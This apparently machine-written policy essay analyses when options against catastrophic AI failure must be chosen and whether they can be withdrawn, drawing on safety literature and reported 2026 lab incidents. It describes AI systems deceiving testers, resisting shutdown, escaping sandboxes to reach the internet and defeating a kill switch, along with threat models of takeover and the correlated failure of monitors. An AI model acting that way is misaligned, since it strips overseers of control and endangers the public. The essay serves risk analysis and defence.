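# Timing and reversibility of options for managing catastrophic AI failure

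## Catastrophic AI failure and the four kinds of response

A catastrophic AI failure is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm on a very large scale through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Examples would include a terrorist group using an AI system to design a pandemic virus, or an AI system escaping its operators' control and shutting down the power supply of several countries. An option is any measure that a developer, a government or a society could take against such a failure. Some options work only if people choose them well in advance, and some cannot be reversed.

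MIT (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 proposed mitigations from only 13 documents. A government would still need to know which of these it must start this year and which it could easily drop later, and it may have little time to find out. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats loss of control as a near-term concern, citing experiments in which AI systems undermined their operators' control by scheming, deceiving and resisting shutdown. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, reports at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for each of 24 AI risks, even if governments and organisations make pragmatic efforts to address it.

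### How large the harm is, and whether anyone recovers

People use "catastrophic" for very different sizes of harm. California's SB 53 (2025), as archived by AGORA, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. The lower threshold makes sense in a law that requires companies to assess risks and report incidents, but the higher one is a better guide for choosing among society-wide options, though the exact number matters less than what happens afterwards.

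An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names extinction as the obvious case and a permanent dystopia as another. Such a catastrophe differs from a recoverable one in more than severity, because people usually make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that humanity cannot learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe.

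The death toll also does not show whether a catastrophe is permanent or recoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never repair, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's future. The third could happen to a large, healthy and prosperous population, but a disaster that killed an enormous number of people could leave the survivors able to rebuild. The paper also warns that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls a harm permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible.

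They write the chance of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe as

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance, once it has happened, of avoiding all three permanent outcomes. Take invented values of 10% for p and 95% for Q. The product is 0.5%. Halving p brings it down to 0.25%, and so does raising Q from 95% to 97.5%. On this measure alone, a modest improvement in humanity's ability to recover is worth as much as preventing half of all catastrophes. (The victims of the catastrophe would see it differently, since only a lower p helps them.) The formula also leaves something out. People might hand over decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they had no realistic means of taking them back, without any disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki give that possibility a separate term, which neither change touches.

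### Preventing, adjusting, delaying, altering

A household with an old gas boiler has all four kinds of option open to it.

Prevention stops a failure from starting. Replacing the corroded flue, for example, keeps carbon monoxide from leaking in the first place. Similarly, an AI developer can filter a model's training data to exclude material on how to make pathogens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such filtering among the priorities for models that anyone can download.

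Adjusting means reducing the harm that a given AI capability or failure does, through preparation, defence, response or recovery. Gruetzemacher's examples include sturdier food and medicine supply chains and spare capacity in the power system, so that a government could shut down infrastructure to contain an AI system without starving its own population. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides adaptation into hindering dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, blocking or softening the initial harm, and limiting the later damage. Hindering dangerous use comes close to preventing, since it can stop an attack before it begins, but it counts as adjusting because it takes the capability as given and works on the world around it.

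The household can also leave the boiler off until the engineer comes on Monday. Delay moves the dangerous capability or event to a later date, as a pause in training more capable models would. If the engineer never comes, the household has gone without heat for nothing. Delaying AI has drawbacks too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that postponing superintelligent AI gives people more time to work out how to make it safe, but also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that a superintelligent system might have reduced.

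Or it can replace the boiler with electric heating, which eliminates the carbon monoxide but puts a load on the old wiring that it wasn't designed to carry. This response is called altering, which means changing the form, source or bearer of the risk without stopping, absorbing or postponing it. For example, instead of an agent that acts in the world, a developer could build a non-agentic system, which answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The system would be less likely to work against its operators, but a user could still ask it for help with a weapon.

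The four kinds of response differ in how they affect the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82%. Preventing lowers the rate. Adjusting mostly leaves the rate unchanged and reduces the loss when a catastrophe happens, although Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation could also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, which would lower the rate too. Delaying keeps the rate low for a time, after which it may immediately return to 2%. Altering replaces the danger with a different one, whose hazard rate may be higher.

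This fourfold division combines distinctions that the literature makes separately. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* contrasts adaptation with interventions that modify what AI systems can do, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* discusses delay on its own. The most similar division comes from climate policy, where "mitigation" and "adaptation" were already familiar terms. In *Responding to Threats of Climate Change Mega-Catastrophes*, Kousky, Rostapshova and colleagues (2010) compare drastic emission cuts, large-scale adaptation and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), with no separate class for delay. They judge each option partly by its flexibility.

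Responses are classified by their effects, so one measure can fall into two classes. For example, a six-month pause is a delay, but it also leads to some adjusting if hospitals use the time to prepare for cyberattacks.

### Two meanings of timing

The alarm in the bedroom goes off in the middle of a leak, but someone had to buy it before the leak began. "When does this option work?" therefore has two answers. One is the point in a failure at which the option acts: before the start, while harm is spreading, or afterwards. The other is the date by which someone must choose it. The second depends on lead time, the time between deciding on an option and its taking effect:

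latest decision date = date on which the option must be working − lead time

A measure that takes effect late in an incident may still need to be prepared early, though people easily assume it can wait. Gruetzemacher proposes "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control, which are automatic interventions that take effect during an incident, like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. Engineers have to install them beforehand. In his case for resilience, he follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in separating incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. When it is impossible, there is no response to plan, so all the useful work has to be done before the incident.

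The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A long lead time makes the dilemma worse because policymakers must choose when they have the least evidence. The dilemma is milder for options that are easy to withdraw.

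### Two meanings of reversibility

Reversibility describes how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo the damage from a failure (reversibility of harm) or withdraw an option they have taken (reversibility of a measure). Both are matters of degree and depend on the time scale. Kousky and colleagues consider a climate catastrophe largely irreversible if nobody could undo it within a period that matters to decision-makers, even if it might reverse over geological time.

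Whether a response can be reversed doesn't depend on whether the harm it addresses can be. A government can quickly lift a pause on AI training, even if it imposed the pause for fear of extinction. But if a developer publishes a model to help companies prevent ordinary fraud, nobody can undo the release, even though banks routinely reimburse fraud losses.

Whether a measure can be switched off is also a poor test of whether it is reversible. In the most extreme response on Gruetzemacher's scale for a hostile AI system, authorities shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to avert an existential outcome. They could later restore power, but people who depended on life-support machines would still be dead, and if copies of the system had survived on scattered devices, the original threat would return. The harm from withdrawing a measure includes any danger that returns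 as a result. Measures can also persist for political reasons, because a legislature may have the power to repeal an ineffective rule but never do so.

### A developer decides whether to publish a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. Suppose a developer is about to train a model and plans to publish its weights. The developer's previous model was good at finding flaws in software, and the new one should be much better, which would help both the people who repair software and the people who break into it.

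*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to publish a model's weights: independent scrutiny, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, local use of sensitive data, and a wider spread of power over the technology. Defenders can also run and adapt an open model on their own machines, so publishing may itself be a way of adjusting. But a developer cannot reverse a release, whereas it can still open a closed model later. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use or roll the model back. Users can strip out the safeguards, a single tampered copy can reach many other people, and nobody has to install a corrected version. The framework's assessment carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that develops open models.

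The dates below are invented. Work begins in month 0, training begins in month 3, and the developer plans to publish the model in month 10. Attackers would need two months to adapt it, so serious attacks could begin in month 12.

| Option | Kind | Must be working by | Lead time | Choose by | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter attack techniques out of the training data | Preventing | Month 3 | 2 months | Month 1 | Yes, by training on the missing material later |
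| Offer the model as a monitored online service and keep the weights | Altering | Month 10 | 3 months | Month 7 | Yes, by publishing the weights |
| Publish the same weights six months later | Delaying | Month 10 | None | Month 10 | Yes, by publishing sooner |
| Pay programmers to repair widely used software | Adjusting | Month 12 | 12 months | Month 0 | It can stop paying; finished repairs remain |

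Repairs take the longest to take effect, so the developer has to order them before the other options. Publication in month 10 ends the other three options for this model. A developer that starts repairs only then will finish them in month 22, ten months after the attacks could have begun.

Delay can also give repairs time to finish, a benefit not shown in its row of the table. Publishing six months later moves the first possible attacks from month 12 to month 18, so a repair programme that starts in month 6 finishes just in time. This works only if no competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when several groups hold the same dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

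With the online service, the developer can watch for abuse and withdraw the model, but the risk is concentrated in one company. A thief might steal the model's weights, and the company gains more control over a powerful system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the centralisation of power as perhaps the most persistent of the risks it covers, and as hard to reverse by technical means alone. The developer could end the service at any time, but other people might find the resulting concentration of power much harder to undo.

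None of this proves that the developer should keep the weights to itself. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, and they note that the largest models need so much computing power that the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. A mistake would be worse if the harm were irreversible. Companies can restore stolen or corrupted records from backups, but nothing could undo the deaths if a model helped someone release a pandemic virus. Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower warning thresholds when testing a model they intend to publish than when testing one they intend to host, because after the upload there is no second line of control to catch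 what the tests missed.

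## Classing options by the point at which they act

A second line of control helps because failures unfold in stages, so people who miss one chance to stop a failure may get another. Several researchers have classed options by the stage at which they act. Their schemes are useful for counting those chances but less useful for deciding when to start work, which also depends on lead time.

### Prevention, response and resilience

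In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) argue that damaging events are common but almost none could kill everyone, because a disaster would have to get past three layers of defence, much like the successive safeguards around a nuclear reactor. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global one. Resilience lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction, for instance because isolated communities with stored food survive and rebuild.

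Each layer corresponds to a stage of the disaster, so the response layer includes any measure that limits damage after the disaster begins, even if people prepared it years earlier.

The chance of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe within some period, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Take invented values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The product is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three brings it down to 0.0005.

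This makes percentage points a poor guide to where the money should go. Taking five points off c, from 0.10 to 0.05, halves the risk. Taking five points off g, from 0.20 to 0.15, removes only a quarter of it, and taking five points off e removes all of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor people could halve the most times with the resources they have. A factor close to 1 is usually hard to halve. For example, g is close to 1 for a large asteroid, because the impact would affect the whole planet before anyone could react. They would therefore spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production. If every layer has a decent chance of working, they would spend on all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. That advice depends on a large budget, since a small one may run out before the cheap improvements in a single layer do.

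They also class each risk by how it starts, how it grows and how it reaches everyone. One of their examples is an AI system that rapidly improves itself and then kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. Nobody foresaw this danger, so no specific preventive measure is ready, and prevention has to rely on general safety practices and on looking for new risks. The damage grows by "leverage", meaning in a few very large steps, which leaves few moments to intervene, although blocking even one step would achieve a lot. An epidemic grows in many smaller steps and usually gives people more chances. The AI system reaches everyone because it is trying to and, unlike a virus, it can anticipate the survivors' plans.

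### When one failure weakens every layer

For an AI system like that, 0.001 would be far too low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how the layers interact. Suppose that the system got past the first layer by deceiving the people who tested it, and that the same abilities help it to disrupt emergency communications and track down survivors. The chance that the catastrophe becomes global might then be 0.8 instead of 0.20, and the chance that it ends in extinction 0.5 instead of 0.05:

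0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04

The risk is now forty times higher, although prevention is exactly as good as before.

The formula is still correct because g and e are defined as the chances that apply once the earlier layer has failed. Estimating them from disasters in which nothing resists the response would be a mistake. If only one in ten of the failures that get past prevention involves such resistance, the total is 0.0049, nearly five times the original figure, and those failures account for about four fifths of it.

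This affects where to spend. A chance of 0.10 is probably easier to halve than one of 0.8, which favours prevention, but separating the layers may be better. If engineers kept emergency communications off every network the system could reach, and this brought g back down to 0.20, the risk would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, whereas halving c would only reduce it to 0.02.

Layers can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. Planes had been diverted there after a terrorist attack at another airport, and the congestion prevented staff from keeping taxiing and departing aircraft on separate routes. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI safeguards may likewise fail at the same time if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. A company that uses copies of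 one AI model to test, authorise and monitor another might think it has three safeguards when it has one.

### From development to impact

The three-layer scheme puts everything that happens before a catastrophe into a single layer. That is too coarse for AI, where a developer, a distributor and a user may each have had a chance to prevent the catastrophe. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses a chain of five events, and someone can intervene just before each one: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact.

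Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write them, hoping to get at an arms manufacturer's files.

| Event | What happens | What people can do just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a model that could write such messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
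| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages, or offer it only as an online service and cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal generates messages to the company's staff | Avoidance: make the staff's names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | An employee is taken in, and the criminal gets the files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
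| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones, and give staff with relevant know-how less reason to work for that state |

The last three interventions all count as adjusting. They would also protect the company against a criminal who wrote the messages by hand.

Although courts impose criminal penalties after a crime, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* classes them as avoidance because the prospect of punishment discourages future crimes.

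Where one event ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. If terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure, the initial harm is the damage to the infrastructure, so a hospital's backup generator is a remedy. A hospital manager might instead count the first death as the initial harm, which would make the generator a defence. The choice makes little difference, because the generator is a way of adjusting under either label.

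Loss of control fits the chain less well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes a version in which nobody intends harm. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better, until AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. Avoidance would mean limiting automation in important roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Defence would include audits and requiring human approval for certain decisions. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, much as competition authorities act against companies.

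The remedy is the weakest of these because it needs officials who can still overrule the AI systems, and the failure is the loss of that ability. The problem with the defences is that they are hard to classify. A rule that a person must approve a decision stops the loss of control from starting, so it is prevention as much as adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* even includes spending on making AI systems act as people wish among its defences, although adaptation was supposed to leave the systems themselves unchanged.

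Sienicki and Sienicki arrange safeguards in a rough order: people evaluate a system, limit its autonomy and access, authorise its actions, monitor it and intervene when something goes wrong. If all of that fails, they preserve essential functions, stabilise the situation and then recover. But the order isn't fixed, and some failures bypass some of these stages. A terrorist can misuse a system that follows instructions perfectly, so making it obedient would not prevent the misuse. Managers may also release a system after evaluators have correctly detected a danger.

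### When fewer catastrophes means a lower recovery rate

The three-layer formula is close to the earlier expression for existential risk, p × (1 − Q). The product c × g is roughly p, the chance of a catastrophe, and e corresponds to 1 − Q, the chance that its consequences are permanent. However, e covers only extinction, whereas 1 − Q also covers permanent collapse and a permanent loss of human influence.

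It is tempting to judge a measure by whether it raises Q. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this, because a measure may mostly prevent the catastrophes from which people would have recovered anyway. Suppose that stricter rules for AI in power grids and banks cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, while the share of catastrophes that are permanent rises from 20% to 30%. (These figures are invented.) It helps to imagine 1,000 possible futures:

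| | Catastrophes | Recoverable | Permanent | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2% |
| After the rules | 50 | 35 | 15 | 1.5% |

The rules have prevented 45 recoverable catastrophes and five permanent ones, and have made nothing worse. But the chance of recovering from a catastrophe that does occur has fallen from 80% to 70%, and anyone who looked only at that number would want to repeal the rules.

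It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge an option only by its effect on recovery. Suppose a government builds excellent recovery services, and the share of catastrophes that are permanent falls from 20% to 16%. If companies become careless as a result and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 10% to 15%, the existential risk rises from 2% to 2.4%.

Both calculations leave out the separate term for a permanent loss of human influence without a catastrophe, and an increase in that term can cancel the gain from a preventive measure. If the rules for power grids and banks worked by transferring more decisions to AI supervisors, and this added half a percentage point to the chance of a gradual and permanent loss of human influence, the total risk would return to its original level. Counting only catastrophes can therefore make a measure look successful when it has only changed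 the form of the danger.

Recovery can begin before the catastrophe ends. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, humanity may reach a permanent outcome while the disaster is still going on, and rebuilding would not reverse extinction. Some of what people call recovery capacity therefore has to protect lives from the first day.

### Schemes that ignore the course of the failure

MIT's taxonomy sorts measures mainly by the kind of work involved. It has four categories, divided into 23 subcategories. Of its 831 mitigations, 248 are under governance and oversight, 101 under technical and security measures, 295 under operational processes and 171 under transparency and accountability. The other 16, including "safety culture", did not fit any category. The taxonomy is most useful for checking whether an organisation has overlooked a measure, such as protection for whistleblowers.

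The researchers tried other arrangements, including one by stage of risk management and one by the life cycle of an AI system. They eventually combined parts of the life cycle with a distinction between technical and human measures, because this fit the largest share of what they had collected. Timing therefore still appears in subcategories such as staged deployment, post-deployment monitoring, and incident response and recovery.

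Only eight mitigations come under staged deployment and 30 under incident response and recovery, compared with 127 under testing and auditing. These counts do not prove that companies neglect response. The researchers caution that the number of mentions does not show how important a measure is or how many organisations have adopted it. The source documents also deal mainly with organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems, so measures such as a hospital's generators were unlikely to appear often.

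The taxonomy separates options with similar effects, which is the bigger problem for anyone planning ahead. A company's promise to stop training beyond a certain capability level would belong under governance, and staged deployment belongs under operational processes, but both delay the danger. The taxonomy includes no assessment of how well measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

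Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years. They consider an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise turns out to be false, and they describe four ways in which that could happen:

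- **Technical plateau:** building such systems proves too difficult.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Only one story has to come true to prevent destruction, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four stories' chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 10% chance of coming true, the product is about 66%; at 50% it is 6.25%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. Because the result varies so widely, the calculation is more useful for finding out what an optimist has to believe than for making predictions.

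This classification resembles the three-layer formula, but the formula's factors are not in chronological order. Cappelen and colleagues put oversight last in the calculation, though engineers would need to have it working before the dangerous systems arrived. A technical plateau is not an option, because nobody can choose how difficult the science is.

A ban counts as a survival story only if it lasts. If governments banned the research for twenty years and then gave up, the cultural plateau story would have failed, even if researchers had used those years to solve alignment. Cappelen and colleagues discuss delay only in a footnote, where they say humanity should aim for longer timelines if every story is going to fail.

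Time does matter in their argument when one story makes another less likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since one accident might hardly change the chance of a ban and its victims would still be dead. The thought experiment depends on an accident large enough to change policy but small enough for humanity to survive. Still, it shows that good prevention may remove the warning that would have led people to act, a drawback that is easy to miss when estimating each safeguard separately.

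### How the schemes fit the four kinds of response

None of these schemes exactly matches the division into preventing, adjusting, delaying and altering. Delay fits worst because it has no layer of its own in the three-layer scheme. Its closest equivalent there is slowing the spread of harm, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat as part of response and consider effective when something else can eventually stop the damage.

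Staged release falls into different classes depending on who describes it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends it to give society more time to adapt, which makes it a delaying and adjusting option. MIT defines staged deployment by the safety checks a system must pass before more people get access, which makes it a delaying and preventing option.

An asterisk in the table marks an option that falls in two classes and appears under both. The last column lists the gaps specific to each scheme. All five also lack categories for how long an option takes to prepare and whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards.

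| Scheme | Preventing | Adjusting | Delaying | Altering | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) | Prevention, including the choice of a safer technology* | Response, including slowing the spread of harm*; resilience | No layer; slowing the spread of harm* | No layer; the choice of a safer technology* | Interactions between layers; permanent outcomes other than extinction |
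| Causal chain (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*) | Training a model to refuse harmful requests; human approval of high-stakes decisions* | Avoidance, defence and remedy, including human approval of high-stakes decisions*; staged release* | Staged release* | Offering a model only as an online service | A separate place for delay; a clear boundary between changing AI and adapting to it |
| Barriers and recovery (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Evaluation, authorisation, limits on access and autonomy* | Intervention, preservation and recovery | No barrier of its own | Limits on autonomy*, such as letting a system recommend but not act | Estimates of how likely each barrier is to fail |
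| Mitigation taxonomy (MIT) | Alignment; testing; staged deployment* | Incident response and recovery | Staged deployment*; promises to stop training | No category of its own | Effectiveness, cost and interactions; most measures outside AI companies |
| Survival stories (Cappelen and colleagues) | A lasting ban; alignment; oversight that disables a system before it acts* | Oversight that disables a system after it has begun to act* | Longer timelines, in a footnote | No story of its own | Recovery after a catastrophe; the value of a temporary ban |

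## Preventing a failure, and when prevention stops being possible

A developer has four main opportunities to prevent a failure: before it trains a model, before its own staff use the model, before customers get access, and before it publishes the weights.

| Before | What the developer can do | Lead time | What ends the opportunity | Can the developer withdraw the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
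| Training | Leave out dangerous data, secure the training environment, or not start | Weeks or months for data and security; none for not starting | The model acquires the dangerous ability | Yes, by training it later |
| Internal use | Keep the model in an isolated test environment | As long as the tests take | Staff connect the model to real systems | Yes, by giving staff access |
| Deployment | Refuse to release the model | As long as the tests take | Customers act on what the model gives them | Yes, by releasing it |
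| Publishing the weights | Keep the weights and guard them against theft | None for keeping them; long for good security | One outsider has a copy | Yes, by publishing |

Every entry in the last column is yes, but the consequences of missing an opportunity vary widely. A developer can still retrain a model or cut off a customer later, but it can't retrieve a copy of the weights that someone else has.

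### Before training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

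*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, identifying weaknesses in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.

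Writing the document may take days, but building the safeguards it describes takes longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed OpenAI's research. In August, engineers still had many workloads to move to safer environments. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

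Waiting until a model is ready for release would be too late, because a model can do harm during training. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) already allowed for this danger by requiring safeguards before deployment for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". Nobody can be sure which threshold a model will reach until it can be tested, so a decision before training has to rely on forecasts, and later decisions on tests of partly trained versions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August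 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, which it admitted was out of date.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that stopping only when a particular model looks dangerous may mean stopping too late. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because there is so much pressure to continue, he expects auditors to end up approving dangerous models. He is criticizing a scheme that blocks deployments, so his objection about timing is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which applies during training. But his objection about safety cases still applies, since OpenAI concedes that its own cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

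The people with vetoes also work for the company that would bear the cost of a delay. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to unreleased models, training data and internal discussions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That should make a weak safety case easier to expose, but would not necessarily let anyone stop the run.

### Before staff or customers use the model

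OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so they do not apply after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research the model has no live internet access. Once employees start using it for practical work, they may connect it to the internet and to the company's messages and code, and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour.

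Regulators may see little of this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses definitions from Californian and EU law, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models, and to internal deployment only in some cases. The decision is largely the company's own. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also relied on their own governing bodies in 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

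A company can quickly revoke a model's access to its systems if the controls work. OpenAI reports that it can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. But Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Even a working switch cannot recover data that the agent has already sent elsewhere.

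The simplest way to prevent a failure before external deployment is not to release the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would continue tasks without asking permission. The case shows that tests can stop a release, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure, because OpenAI gave up only one release and kept most of its investment. Its previous model was less than a month old, and it hoped to use the same base model for later versions.

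Companies can't test for everything, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion makes sense because slow and repairable harm leaves time for correction after release. Requiring that a risk be measurable is more of a problem, because a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems might be impossible to reverse yet hard to measure at any point.

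### Publishing or losing the weights

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats publishing a model's weights and offering it through an online interface as two forms of deployment. The main difference between them appears when the developer discovers a mistake. Roughly,

number of misuses = misuses per day × (days until someone notices + days until someone can stop them)

Suppose, using invented figures, a flaw in a model's safeguards leads to one serious misuse every ten days, and the developer notices after 20 days. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it that day, after two misuses. If the weights are public, the misuse continues until the model is obsolete or defences are good enough to stop it. If that takes three years, there will be about 110 misuses, and noticing the flaw sooner would make no difference unless it helped the defenders.

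Hosting's advantage is slightly smaller than the comparison suggests, because some customers who lose access will switch to another model, and withdrawing a model doesn't help the first two victims. If one misuse could start a pandemic, neither form of deployment would leave enough time, and the decision would have to come before anyone outside the company had access.

Theft can be worse than publication. A developer that publishes a model chooses the date, can test the model with publication in mind, and gives defenders the same copy as attackers. After a theft, only the thief has the extra copy, and the developer may not know it exists. However, the thief may keep the weights private, in which case fewer people can misuse them. A model that a company has rightly decided never to release is still dangerous if someone steals it, which is one of Westover's main objections to schemes that only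 block deployments. He adds that thieves could take the methods for building the model instead. Security therefore has to be in place before training produces anything worth stealing, and a company cannot make up for starting late by refusing to deploy.

### When more developers can build the same model

The four opportunities are open to whoever builds the model, so prevention is easier when few companies can build it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that restricting AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the cost of training a model of a given capability falls and the number of developers grows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost halves every year. It would cost $125 million after three years and about $1 million after ten. If each developer independently has a 98% chance of obeying a rule against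 building the model, the chance that all of them obey is 90% with five developers but only 36% with fifty.

One reply is that the frontier stays expensive because the leading companies spend their savings on larger models. New abilities should then appear first in a handful of companies, which a government can watch. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus can still do so after better models appear, so an expensive frontier only delays that danger. But if a model is dangerous because it outclasses everyone's defences, controlling the few leading companies may be enough.

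Controlling the leaders may also slow everyone else. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months and thinks it is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. But anyone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Even if open models usually trail the best closed ones, a single publication or theft can give people in a day capabilities that they would otherwise have waited years to afford as costs fell.

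### What experts expect of mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study involved 272 experts and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

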